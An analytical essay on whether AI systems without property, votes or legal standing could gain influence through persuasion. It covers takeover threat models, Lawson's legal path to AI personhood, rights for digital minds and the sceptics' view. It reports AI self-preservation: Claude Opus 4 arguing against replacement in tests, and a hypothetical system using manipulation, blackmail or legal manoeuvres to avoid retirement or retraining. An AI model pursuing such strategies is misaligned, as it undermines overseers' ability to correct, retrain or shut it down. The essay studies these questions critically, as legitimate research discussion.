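# Whether AI Systems Can Gain Influence Through Persuasion When They Lack Property, Votes or Legal Standing

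## What it means for AI systems to lack property, votes and legal standing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude do not own anything or vote, and they cannot bring lawsuits. But they answer questions, give advice and argue for positions in ordinary language, and they reach very large audiences. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview by the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, OpenAI's chief executive said that 10% of the world's people used ChatGPT in a single week of October 2025.

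Formal power is power that law or office confers, such as the power to own property, make contracts, vote or sue. Influence is the broader ability to change what others decide or do, with or without formal power. A newspaper columnist who holds no office, for example, can have a lot of influence. The dispute is over whether AI systems can build up influence by talk alone, and whether that influence could replace formal power or turn into it.

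AI persuasion has only recently become a subject in its own right. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed persuasion and manipulation among the skills that bring significant power at an advanced level, alongside scientific research, hacking and military strategy. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, focused entirely on persuasion and warned that highly persuasive systems, once they were everywhere, could contribute to people losing control of their own future. In October 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman posted a forecast, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, that he expected AI systems to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before they surpassed people in general intelligence, and that strange outcomes might follow.

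Burtell and Woodside compared AI and human persuaders without running experiments, and they identified both advantages and disadvantages for AI. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. It does not tire, costs little to run, and can check in with a person as often as persuasion requires. But it has no body or first-hand experience, which makes its restaurant reviews, for example, worth less. People also often distrust new technology, especially when they distrust the company behind it. These points all concern how well an AI system talks, and none depends on its having formal power. Influence also depends on what a speaker can do when the listener refuses.

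### The three formal powers

Property lets its owner pay people. Owners can hire a lawyer, fund a campaign, reward a friend and stop rewarding someone who lets them down. Because money is useful to nearly everyone, owners only have to convince the people they pay that the payment will arrive.

Votes give elected officials who want to keep their seats a reason to find out what voters want before voters ask for it, and to fear angry voters. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so officials attend to groups of voters, whether or not anyone finds those groups' arguments persuasive.

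Legal standing is the right to bring a claim before a court in one's own name. It lets people enforce promises, as when a tenant sues a landlord for breaking a lease. It also lets them prevent harm, since a court can order someone not to do something they are planning. Without standing, the other powers are insecure. For example, a person who owns a house but cannot go to court over it keeps the house only as long as stronger neighbours leave it alone.

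An entity can have some of these rights without the others. Companies can own property and sue, but they cannot vote. Married women in the nineteenth-century United States could write books that copyright protected, although the law forbade them to own the copyright. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives that last example in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case that also illustrates how far AI systems are from having such rights. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The court upheld the refusal. It reasoned that copyright is a kind of property that belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so something that cannot own property cannot be an author under the current statute. It also noted that selling a copyright takes a signature, which machines lack the legal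 capacity to give. The statute treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them, and it presumes that they have an owner who services and repairs them. The judges were interpreting one statute about one kind of property and did not decide what rights a legislature might create, but the statute's assumption that a machine is a thing with an owner is the ordinary one.

### A product with an owner

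In commercial terms, an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a company produces by training and runs on computers it owns or rents. The company decides what the model is for, changes its behaviour by training it further, and withdraws it when a better one is ready. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in line with their number. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so retirement need not be final. Anthropic made this promise publicly and voluntarily, and no model could sue the company for breaking it.

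Anthropic is unusually open about the imbalance. Its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it hopes the model will have, compares Claude to an employee who believes in the company's mission, but says the comparison fails in Claude's rights and freedoms, its compensation, and the kind of consent it has given. It also asks Claude to accept correction and modification under legitimate human oversight. If Claude comes to disagree, it cannot resign, join a union or sue, as an employee could. Anthropic says it wants to know about such disagreement and could change its approach as a result, though it would weigh any change against its commercial strategy and other considerations.

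### An AI system that would rather not be retired

One example can help test the arguments on all sides. Suppose a company announces that it will retire an AI system in six months, and the system would rather stay in service, in the sense that it argues for staying in conversation after conversation and chooses the arguments that seem likely to work. Whether it feels anything is a separate question. The system can only talk to its users and the company's staff. It has no money, no accounts and no way to copy itself to another computer.

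An AI system without property, votes or legal standing must find people who will act for it. If it owned property, it could rent its own computers. If it had enough votes, it could get a legislator to take an interest in policy on retiring AI systems. If it had legal standing, it could ask a judge to halt its shutdown while a court heard its case.

Parts of the example have already happened. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other options, it turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, was mostly neutral about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed it, but it asked for a standard interview process and more help for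 users attached to particular models. Anthropic acted on both requests.

The case of Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, went further. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that in its retirement interviews the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside of answering users. The company suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Staff committed to reviewing its weekly essays and posting them by hand for at least three months, with a right of veto they meant to use rarely. Anthropic also kept the model available to paying customers.

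The episode shows that a model's stated wishes can change what a company does when the cost is low and the company is already inclined to listen. Anthropic set up the interview, asked about preferences and proposed the blog. Opus 3 had not pleaded to stay and said it was at peace with its retirement. Anthropic chose it for continued access largely because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not committed to doing the same for other models. The episode does not show whether a model's wishes would have any effect if keeping it in service were expensive and the company had already made up its mind.

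### Power, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Writers on AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems seize control from people, use "power" in a broad sense. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) follows Carlsmith in defining it as, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money or control of a useful technology. Carlsmith also counts social influence, and his examples of power-seeking include getting people to do things on the system's behalf, increasing their reliance on it, and manipulating public debate. On this definition, the system facing retirement has a reason to seek power whatever its other aims, because almost any aim is easier to pursue while it is still running.

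Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get another person to do what they otherwise would not. Persuasion first gives the speaker power-over, and only over the person listening. It becomes power-to when that person has something the speaker can use, such as money, a vote or a signature. A system that has won over ten thousand people who have no say in whether it is retired may be no better off than before.

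Much of the literature on AI takeover discusses persuasion late or not at all. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will already have acquired substantial power, and mentions shaping people's beliefs and preferences in a footnote, as a related case that raises similar issues. Bales also asks whether a powerful AI system would get human labour by force or by trade, and notes that trade is often safer and takes fewer resources, as it does between nations. A system without property would struggle to trade. It cannot pay wages, and the one thing it has to offer, its work, is already its owner's to sell, so it has to rely on what it can say to people.

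Persuasion changes people's beliefs or actions by giving them reasons or appeals they can inspect and reject. Manipulation does so by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Coercion leaves beliefs alone and makes the consequences of refusing worse, usually with a threat. The system in the example persuades if it truthfully points out that thousands of users depend on it. It manipulates if it invents a safety fault in its replacement. It can also coerce with words alone, by threatening to reveal an engineer's secret that it has learned.

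Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion more loosely, as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. This suits their purpose, since it is hard to say what an AI system intends, but the definition covers honest arguments, tricks and accidents alike. The narrower terms are also hard to apply, because the same sentence can be either persuasion or manipulation. Carlsmith observes that a system trying to gain influence would have an incentive to appeal to people's ethical concern about how they treat it, whether or not that concern was legitimate, and he expects that in some cases it will be. "Please do not switch me off, it would be a wrong to me" is persuasion if the system has grounds for it and manipulation otherwise, and at present a listener cannot reliably tell which it is.

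### How words can become power

A speaker without formal power can gain from talk in three ways, and they differ in who ends up holding what.

An AI system may have influence through a human intermediary, a person who uses their own money, vote, signature or legal rights on its behalf. In the example, a devoted user might pay for advertisements against the retirement, or an employee might lobby from inside. Burtell and Woodside describe a real case from 2022, when Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Over many conversations he became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never meant the model to convince him of anything. His supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and he took it to the public. LaMDA had no formal power, but it influenced a person who had some, and he lost much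 of his own standing by acting on its behalf, without changing Google's mind.

A decision-maker may take an AI system's advice without any campaign or formal transfer of authority. Altman described an extreme form of this to Cowen, in which an AI system makes the real decisions at OpenAI while he stays on for the public side of the job. He thought that AI systems might mostly run one sizeable division of the company within a small single-digit number of years. A person would still sign the contracts. If the executives who must decide on the retirement routinely ask the system to analyze the costs, it could have a large influence on the outcome that an outsider would struggle to see.

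Someone with authority may also grant the system a right. A legislature could forbid companies to delete models, or a court could recognise some form of legal personhood, the status of an entity that can hold rights and duties in law. Only this one of the three turns influence into formal power. The other two can end when an intermediary loses interest or an executive stops asking, but a right binds even people who were never persuaded, until someone repeals it. A concession like the Opus 3 blog resembles a right but does not bind people in this way.

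No speaker fully controls the effects of persuasion. Burtell and Woodside cite Upton Sinclair, who wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but the public demanded food safety standards instead. An AI system's plea against being retired might likewise lead to a rule that chatbots must not discuss their own retirement.

### Whose ends the words serve

Most persuasive AI is used on someone's behalf. A campaign instructs a model to argue for its candidate, or a shop has one recommend its products, and the campaign or shop benefits if the persuasion works. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure this kind, with a researcher assigning the model a position and then checking whether people moved towards it. Much of what Burtell and Woodside fear also involves people using AI to persuade others. They expect persuasive power to shift towards those with money, data and AI expertise,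 and they imagine a public whose beliefs depend on the few people who administer the systems. This would gravely concentrate power among people rather than give it to AI systems.

Persuasion is self-interested when a system chooses what to say in order to advance an end of its own that nobody assigned, as when the system in the example argues for its own survival. This need not involve consciousness or selfishness in the human sense. According to Bales, it might arise because developers build systems to pursue goals, since such systems are useful, or because training produces goal-directed behaviour that nobody planned. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts steps in the argument that it will and partly because he expects people to reduce the risk.

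An AI system that persuades on instruction relies on the formal power of whoever instructs it. The campaign buys the advertising, signs the contracts and answers in court if something goes wrong. Property holders already spend heavily on persuasion. According to Burtell and Woodside, the world spent over $700 billion on advertising in 2021, about 0.75% of its output. A system arguing for itself has no such sponsor, and in the retirement case it must persuade the party that has the money. An experiment in which a model moves opinion on a tax policy is therefore evidence of skill in argument, but much weaker evidence of what a system could achieve against its owner's wishes.

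Altman has since raised a possibility that fits neither description. In the 2025 interview, he said he worried less about deliberate takeover than about a single model that talks with the whole world, learns from it, and "subtly convinces you of something" without intending to. Cowen replied that, in his experience as a professor, people are hard to persuade. If Altman is right, public opinion could change a lot without anyone directing it, and it is not obvious that the AI system would gain anything.

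### Many copies of a few models

AI systems are only partly comparable to immigrants or colonial subjects who live under laws they had no part in making. Bales notes that it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another, and so how to count them. A company trains one model and runs many instances of it in parallel, each in its own conversation, and an instance may lose its memory when the conversation ends. It is unclear whether the weights, the instance, or the character that all the instances share would hold the property or cast the vote. Copying makes voting harder still because, as Carlsmith points out, artificial systems are far easier to duplicate than brains. Whoever controlled the copying would determine how many voters there were.

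AI systems can spread a message without the organisation a human movement needs. A movement has to recruit speakers, train them and keep them to the message. A model that tends to argue against its own retirement will do so in every conversation where the subject comes up, even if they all happen on the same day. Burtell and Woodside think that persuading millions of people directly, instead of waiting for them to persuade one another, could shift mass opinion quickly.

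Being copies of one model also weakens AI systems' influence. The same complaint from a million copies is closer to the testimony of one witness than to that of a million workers. A company that dislikes what its model has been telling people can retrain it once and change what every instance on its servers says, but it has no such control over copies running elsewhere. Burtell and Woodside point out that many organisations publish their models' weights for anyone to run, and that a thief who obtained unpublished weights could spread copies across the internet, where the owner could not change them.

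## The view that persuasion can replace formal power

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, thinks they could take control by talking to people. MIT Sloan reported him saying that even if AI systems cannot pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". He expects them to realise quickly that control helps with other goals, and expects systems much smarter than humans to be very good at manipulating people. Heren's *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans* reports that he compared AI and humans to adults and three-year-olds, whom adults could easily persuade. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar worry about the law. He argued at Davos in January 2026 that AI will take over everything made of words, including laws, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

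Hinton talks about manipulation, which people can resent and punish once they discover it. The argument is harder to rebut if it relies on persuasion that people would still accept after learning how it worked.

### Five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises.

1. The AI system has an aim of its own, such as staying in service, and pursues it across many conversations.
2. It has an audience that includes people with money, votes, signatures or legal rights.
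3. It can change what some of those people believe or want.
4. The people it persuades act on its behalf, even at some cost to themselves.
5. What they win for it lasts, and makes the next gain easier.

If all five hold, the system can get much of what property, votes and legal standing would have given it by persuading people who already have them.

On this view, an AI system can gain influence even if most of its pleas fail. A model that makes its case in a million conversations and wins one committed supporter in every ten thousand ends up with a hundred supporters. If their gains last and the failed pleas do the model no harm, a very low success rate is enough. The owner can undermine this strategy, though, by noticing the pleas and retraining the model.

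Popular chatbots have an audience. It is less certain that they have aims, but the argument that they could gain influence through persuasion may not require them to. The philosopher Bradford Saad points out in *Why digital minds could be a big deal* that convincing people you deserve moral consideration helps with many other kinds of persuasion, such as changing their politics. Developers who train models to be persuasive could therefore end up with models that argue they deserve moral consideration, even if nobody wanted that and the models had no prior wish for rights.

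The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. If that pattern continued, a thousandfold increase would add a little over five points. That would be useful to a campaign but far smaller than the advantage in Hinton's comparison, that of an adult over three-year-olds. Persuasiveness could also grow because current training methods may reward models for manipulating users, and because people who grow attached to AI systems and rely on their advice may become easier to influence. The evidence on how much any of this will add is limited.

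This view depends most on the premise that persuaded people will act. Agreeing with a chatbot requires no sacrifice, but suing a company, giving money or risking a job does. Employers can pay people to act and courts can order them to, but a system without formal power has to get the same help without pay or compulsion. Its gains also last only if people keep defending them. Supporters might use their own powers on the system's behalf or persuade those in authority to give it powers of its own.

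### Lawson's legal path

Michael Lawson's *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy* describes how an AI system could work through human intermediaries to change the law. He thinks films have taught people to fear hard power, meaning physical force, and to neglect soft power, in which he includes persuasion, deception and coercion. He considers a system whose aims conflict with ours more likely to try to change the rules of human oversight than to try to beat us under the existing ones. Laws change all the time, and changing them takes research, writing and strategy, which suit an AI system.

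The system would find people to file lawsuits that served its interests. It would ghostwrite scholarship and amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court) and draft bills for legislators. It would look for ambiguous statutes and for precedents in which the law had recognised something nonhuman. Its early goals could be small, such as a ruling that it can suffer a legally significant harm, and each recognition would support a claim to the next. The furthest goal would be legal personhood, which would allow the system to own land, fund political campaigns, hire people and sue.

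In the retirement example from the previous section, a customer who has built a business around the system might sue over its withdrawal, using arguments the system drafted. The court orders a year's notice to protect customers. A second plaintiff cites that ruling and asks that the company consult users before it retires any model. A legislator then introduces a bill that would let a guardian speak for a model before its owner deletes it. Only the bill treats the system as having interests of its own, and by then it may look like a small step.

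Lawson supports the path with a list of precedents. Courts can appoint guardians for animals, and corporations have rights of free speech. New Zealand and Ecuador have recognised the rights of rivers and ecosystems. Wyoming, Tennessee, Vermont and Utah let people register certain blockchain programs, called decentralized autonomous organizations, as a kind of company. The list is good evidence that an entity can have legal rights without a human body or mind, but poor evidence that it can gain them by persuasion, since in every case people campaigned for the change for their own reasons. The rivers, for example, did not have to persuade anyone, and people were not afraid of them.

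Lawson's boldest suggestion is that free speech law in the United States could protect an AI system from being retrained. If a court decided that some of the system's output was protected speech, he argues, the protection might extend to all the processing that produced it, and engineers could not interfere. He presents this as a possibility and cites no ruling that goes so far.

### Three chat models draft a petition

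Lawson also tried out the early steps. He asked Claude Sonnet 4, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.5 which legal path they would take if they wanted greater legal recognition. Each proposed seeking full legal personhood. When he had the models attack one another's proposals, they all agreed that this goal was too ambitious. He kept it anyway and had each model evaluate the other two plans until the three converged on one strategy. The strategy specified the legal arguments, the supporting case law and the court district where the arguments would have the best chance. The models then drafted the petition to open the case.

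Lawson wanted the petition to show that existing models could do the research and drafting, and the exercise is reasonable evidence that they can. He did not mean the petition to be a working legal document, and nobody filed it. The exercise provides little evidence for the other premises, because Lawson supplied the aim himself when he asked what the models would do if they wanted recognition, and he organised every round of the discussion.

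A system would still need a lawyer to file it. Lawson thinks this might be easy, given the tendency of AI systems to blackmail people. But blackmail is coercion, and a lawyer who files under threat has a strong reason to go to the police. If the path depends on blackmailing the lawyer, it gives little support to the idea that persuasion is enough.

### Why Gödel's theorem does not supply a loophole

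Lawson argues that every complex legal system contains some logical path for expanding AI rights, and that an advanced AI will see it. He bases this argument on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematics has unavoidable gaps. Legal systems also consist of symbols and language, Lawson reasons, so they must have the same kind of gaps.

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. A formal system has a precise language, a set of axioms and rules of inference, and anyone can check mechanically whether a series of formulas is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines such a system as complete if, for every statement in its language, one can prove either the statement or its negation. It is consistent if one can never prove both. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete,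 because its language always includes some statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

No mechanical test can establish whether a judgment follows from a statute, because judges must interpret words like "reasonable", weigh precedents against each other and sometimes overrule them. Garon therefore argues in *Fuller and Godel* that incompleteness in Gödel's sense does not apply to law on its own terms. Legal scholars have debated this for decades. Greenberg and Brown examined claims from the Critical Legal Studies movement that results in logic prevent the law from settling every dispute, and others have defended a looser analogy between gaps in mathematics and gaps in law.

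Even if the analogy holds, Lawson's conclusion does not follow. The law would leave some questions open, but rights for AI systems need not be among them. A judge who finds a gap in the law still has to decide the case, and can decide it against the AI system. If gaps guaranteed a path to any legal result, they would also guarantee a path to banning AI systems.

Lawson adds that Gödel proved, but never published, that the rules of the US Constitution could not prevent a dictatorship. No such proof is known. *Gödel and the Constitution of the United States* reproduces a second-hand account in which Gödel studied the Constitution for his citizenship interview and, the day before the interview, told his friend Oskar Morgenstern that he had found a "logical-legal possibility" of transforming the country. Guerra-Pujol (2025), in *Gödel's Loophole*, writes that Gödel "reportedly" discovered a flaw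 and describes his own earlier account of that flaw as conjecture. *The loophole in the U.S. Constitution* (2007) quotes the philosopher Peter Suber, who thinks Gödel noticed that the amendment clause limits how people may amend the Constitution but not what they may change. Natelson doubts that Gödel had this in mind. If Suber is right, using the loophole would require persuading supermajorities in Congress and the states, which is about the hardest task of persuasion in American politics.

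Guerra-Pujol believes that a would-be dictator could very likely exploit such a loophole, citing the history of Central Europe between the wars. In March 1933 the president and both vice-presidents of the lower house of Austria's parliament resigned so that they could vote on a disputed measure, which left nobody to preside. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss declared that parliament had eliminated itself and took over its powers. When opposition members tried to meet again, the police kept them out on his orders. Dollfuss could use the gap in the rules as a pretext because he already held office and commanded the police. An AI system that found a similar gap would hold no office and command no police.

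Lawson's argument would be almost as strong without Gödel, because statutes are often ambiguous and lawyers regularly win cases by exploiting the ambiguity. But ambiguity only gives something to argue to a litigant, who still has to persuade the judge.

### Caviola's argument that people might grant rights willingly

People might also give AI systems rights without litigation, because they come to think it is the right thing to do. Lucius Caviola, who studies how people think about the moral status of AI, has described how this could happen, though he says he is very unsure how plausible it is. He writes about digital minds, which he defines as computer systems with a capacity for welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them. Most of his scenarios require only that people believe a system has this capacity.

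Caviola distinguishes two kinds of digital mind by what they want. Willing digital servants are content to serve their owners and accept being property and being switched off. Society might protect them from harm, as it protects pets, but they would not ask for more. Self-determining digital minds want to run their own lives. They object to being owned or switched off and demand economic, legal and civil rights.

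Caviola gives several reasons why companies might not build only servants, despite their apparent incentive to do so. Some customers may find a companion inauthentic if it has no wishes of its own. A digital copy of a dead relative would hardly be convincing if it did not mind being deleted. Some people may think it wrong to create a being that is happy to be a slave. A desire for self-determination could also emerge by accident, either because AI agents that have it achieve their goals better or because servants with flexible preferences change over time.

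Sympathy could then lead to rights in stages. People who live and work with such systems come to see them as conscious. When a companion says it does not want to be switched off, its user feels that ignoring the request would be wrong. The systems then ask for pay or a vote, and might refuse to work in protest. People who already accept that the systems matter morally may start to see denying them rights as a form of slavery. Caviola adds that a court could act first, by interpreting an existing law to cover some digital minds. Legislators might also grant rights for convenience, as they did with corporations. Rights could be difficult to take back once granted.

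The moral arguments are already available. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She has to live under social and legal rules but cannot vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord. The company that made her does not even let her develop political views, because it does not want to annoy its customers. Anyone who accepts that Emma's mind is like ours will find this treatment hard to defend.

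Persuasion also would not require everyone to agree that AI systems can feel. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the philosopher John Rawls's political definition of a person as anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of what makes life good. They argue that a system without feelings could have both capacities, and would then be a source of valid claims on society. They do not believe that current systems qualify, and expect that developers would have to build these capacities deliberately.

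The argument implies that developers have a great deal of influence, because they choose what kind of minds to build. If they can reliably make willing servants, and customers are satisfied with them, nobody asks for the larger rights. Caviola recognises that people may strongly oppose empowering digital minds because they see the danger. His argument is strongest in cases where people feel sympathy before they see the risk.

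### What the experts forecast

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI and policy researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median participant gave a 50% chance that one would exist by 2050. For the questions about society, participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then forecast conditions ten years after its creation.

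| Forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds consistently claim to have good or bad experiences | 88% | 76.2% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 consistently claim to deserve legal protection from harm | 80% | 68.8% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 consistently claim to deserve civil rights | 70% | 57.4% |
| Share of citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% | 62.5% |
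| Share of citizens who favour basic protection from harm | 50% | 51.7% |
| Share of citizens who favour civil rights as well | 30% | 32.3% |
| Chance that digital minds' rights become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% | 43.5% |

In the median answers, digital minds ask for civil rights and most people oppose granting them. Only a tenth of the participants who answered expected a majority of citizens to favour these rights. Participants were more hopeful about protection from harm, which would stop an owner from hurting a system but would not give the system any means to act.

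The threshold of 10,000 is also low. Several participants noted that a few companion apps could reach it even if nearly all other systems stayed silent. The median participant expected 14% of AI systems designed for social interaction to claim experiences they did not have. One suggested reason was that a misaligned system might do so to win empathy or avoid being shut down.

Participants disagreed about how well the pleas would work. Some thought digital minds would do better than animals because they can make their case in human language. Others pointed out that people condemn factory farms but keep buying the meat, and that companies may train their systems not to make such claims.

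Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important, and they place more weight on the reasons than on the numbers. The survey also did not ask what would change public opinion. Half of all citizens might come to favour protection because of philosophers, films or affection for their own AI companions, with little influence from AI systems' arguments.

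### How copying could turn votes into a majority

Giving digital minds the vote would have much larger consequences than giving it to any human group, because AI systems are so easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a population explosion that would take humans centuries could take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. Suppose a country with 200 million human voters gave a vote to an AI system and each of its copies. If the number of copies doubled every month, they would outnumber the human voters after 28 months. They could then change the tax system and property law.

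Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would probably change the constitution so that nobody could win an election by making the most "voting-clones". One remedy is to make the original share its vote with its copies. If a system ran as a thousand copies, each would have a thousandth of a vote, and the system would gain no votes by copying itself.

The remedy depends on counting AI systems, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think is harder than it looks because copies might also merge. If a system split into a thousand copies, which led different lives for a year before half of them merged, an electoral office would have no familiar rule for counting the voters. Caviola's more radical proposal is that digital minds govern themselves in their own jurisdictions and have no vote in human ones. He also notes that even a small number of digital minds might gain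 disproportionate influence if some of them were more fanatically committed to a cause than any human.

An AI system with the right to vote could multiply its votes by copying itself, but legislators would first have to grant it that right. They can foresee the copying, and the more power a right would give AI systems, the more reason they have to refuse it or attach conditions. They might consider property and contract rights less dangerous, so a persuasive system might do better to ask for those.

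### Whether copying would keep AI systems poor

Caviola raises a serious objection to the idea that economic rights would make digital minds powerful. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run a copy that does work worth $50 an hour to an employer. Anyone who can start another copy has a reason to do so, and each new copy competes for the same jobs. The wage falls until it is close to $1, which is just enough for a copy to pay for its own computing. Caviola calls this digital subsistence. The copies would have the right to save and invest, but no money left over to do so.

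Digital minds would also have little bargaining power. A human workforce can strike because replacing it is slow and expensive. If digital minds tried to form a union, an employer could hire or create similar minds that had no interest in joining.

Caviola says some digital minds might still become rich if something limited the competition. A mind could own the rights to its own personality or inventions, or hold shares in a company. If computing power, energy or specialised hardware were scarce, it would enrich any digital mind that already owned some. A law could restrict copying or set a minimum wage. But most of these exceptions depend on further legal protection, so the digital minds would again have to persuade the people who make and enforce the law.

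The wage objection is strong if digital minds have only economic rights. It is much weaker if they can vote, because the copying that lowers their wages also increases their numbers, and a poor majority can vote itself an income. Shulman and Bostrom show that if everyone received an equal universal basic income and the digital population kept growing, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. The wage objection therefore makes the argument depend on the vote, which is the right legislators have the most reason to withhold.

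### Human allies with motives of their own

An AI system may not need to persuade people to make sacrifices if helping it also helps them, which is the best support for the premise that people will act. In *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights* (Mises Wire), Jimmy Licon expects conflict over AI rights because people are already falling in love with chatbots and mourning companions that companies delete. Elsewhere, Licon predicts that a large group of voters will lobby to protect their relationships with AI, whether or not AI has any moral standing. A user who wants to keep a companion has as direct an interest in the outcome as a tenant facing eviction. That interest could make a 30% minority more effective than a majority without strong feelings.

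Affection is selective, however, and Caviola compares the likely result to the way people care for pets but ignore animals in factory farms. Customers may insist that their AI companions seem happy and never think about the systems that do background work for the same company. A system that processes invoices may have few human allies, however good its arguments are.

Businesses could be allies too. Licon draws on the standard idea in public choice theory (the economic study of politics) that small groups with a lot to gain tend to out-lobby large groups whose members each lose a little. Developers and advocacy organisations would gain a lot from favourable rules for AI companions, while taxpayers and people whose needs received less attention would each lose a little. But Caviola points out that companies stand to gain trillions of dollars from owning AI workers, and would lose that money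 if the workers owned themselves. A developer might well lobby for a law that recognises relationships with its companions but against one that lets them leave.

Political parties might take up the issue for reasons that have little to do with AI. Licon argues that because one vote hardly ever matters, voters lose nothing by being wrong about AI consciousness. Disagreeing with their own side can hurt them badly, so their beliefs become signals of loyalty, and they reward anyone who supplies respectable arguments for those beliefs. Since nobody can settle whether an AI system is conscious, both sides will have plenty of arguments. Once a party has adopted AI rights, its supporters may defend them even if they have never heard an AI system ask for rights.

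Caviola expects strong forces on both sides, with emotional attachment and ethical concern favoring AI rights, and financial interests and fear of losing control opposing them. He compares the dispute to those over abortion, animal rights and slavery. He thinks a civil war over AI rights is very unlikely, but notes that the American Civil War was also about wealth and political power, which AI rights could redistribute. He also thinks most people may not care. Participants in his survey with Saad said the political left might naturally support AI rights but could hesitate because it distrusts the technology industry.

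Saad argues that if some AI systems won legal protection, unprotected systems that stood to benefit would have an incentive to argue for extending it. A badly designed scheme could help AI systems gain power or escape measures meant to control them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same danger while making a case for rights to hold property, make contracts and sue. These could prevent serious injustice, but some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

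Allies who act for their own reasons are more dependable than people who have merely lost an argument, but the system has less control over what they ask for. Marr reports Harari's worry that AI "immigrants" will have doubtful loyalties and will probably serve companies or governments in China or the United States. If such a sponsor helped an AI system gain legal personhood, the system might own property on paper and still do what the sponsor wanted. Devoted users could pose the same problem. In the retirement case, they might win a law that keeps the system running, unchanged, as the company's property, for as long as they want to talk to it.

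## The view that words without resources stay weak

Most sceptics accept that AI systems argue well, but doubt that this gets a speaker very far when it has nothing else to offer. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, compared with winning people's attention and, harder still, changing a view they already hold. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, notes that the best evidence for AI persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to sit down with a chatbot, an incentive people don't have in ordinary life.

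Getting people's attention is expensive even for campaigns that use AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. So although AI makes arguments nearly free to produce, it cuts a campaign's costs by only a quarter to a half. A system without money cannot pay even the lower price. A popular chatbot has an advantage because its users come to it, but they come for help with tasks such as a recipe or a tax form. To talk about its own retirement, the chatbot would have to change the subject without driving them away.

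### Advice against people's own interests

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think intelligence matters less than power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans became powerful by using technology, and they can use AI too, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them. Machines win easily at chess because human limitations there are so severe, but Narayanan and Kapoor believe that much of the outcome in persuasion depends on chance and that trained people already perform close to the limit.

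They also criticise the usual tests for not showing whether a model could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Some tests only measure whether people say they believe a claim after talking to a model, which requires no sacrifice. Others measure whether people will make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway.

The reply *AI is not normal technology* argues that evidence will falsify the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Part of the essay's reasoning, that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion, already looks wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat skilled and highly motivated human persuaders. The prediction itself still stands because it is narrower and concerns only persuading people to act against their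 own interests. An engineer who risks her job to stop a model's retirement gives up much more than someone who donates a bonus.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason to expect resistance. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that communication can evolve only if it benefits both sides on average. If listening usually harmed listeners, they would evolve to stop listening. Humans accept far more information from one another than chimpanzees do, and he thinks they can do so safely because they check what they hear and who is telling them, which he calls "open vigilance".

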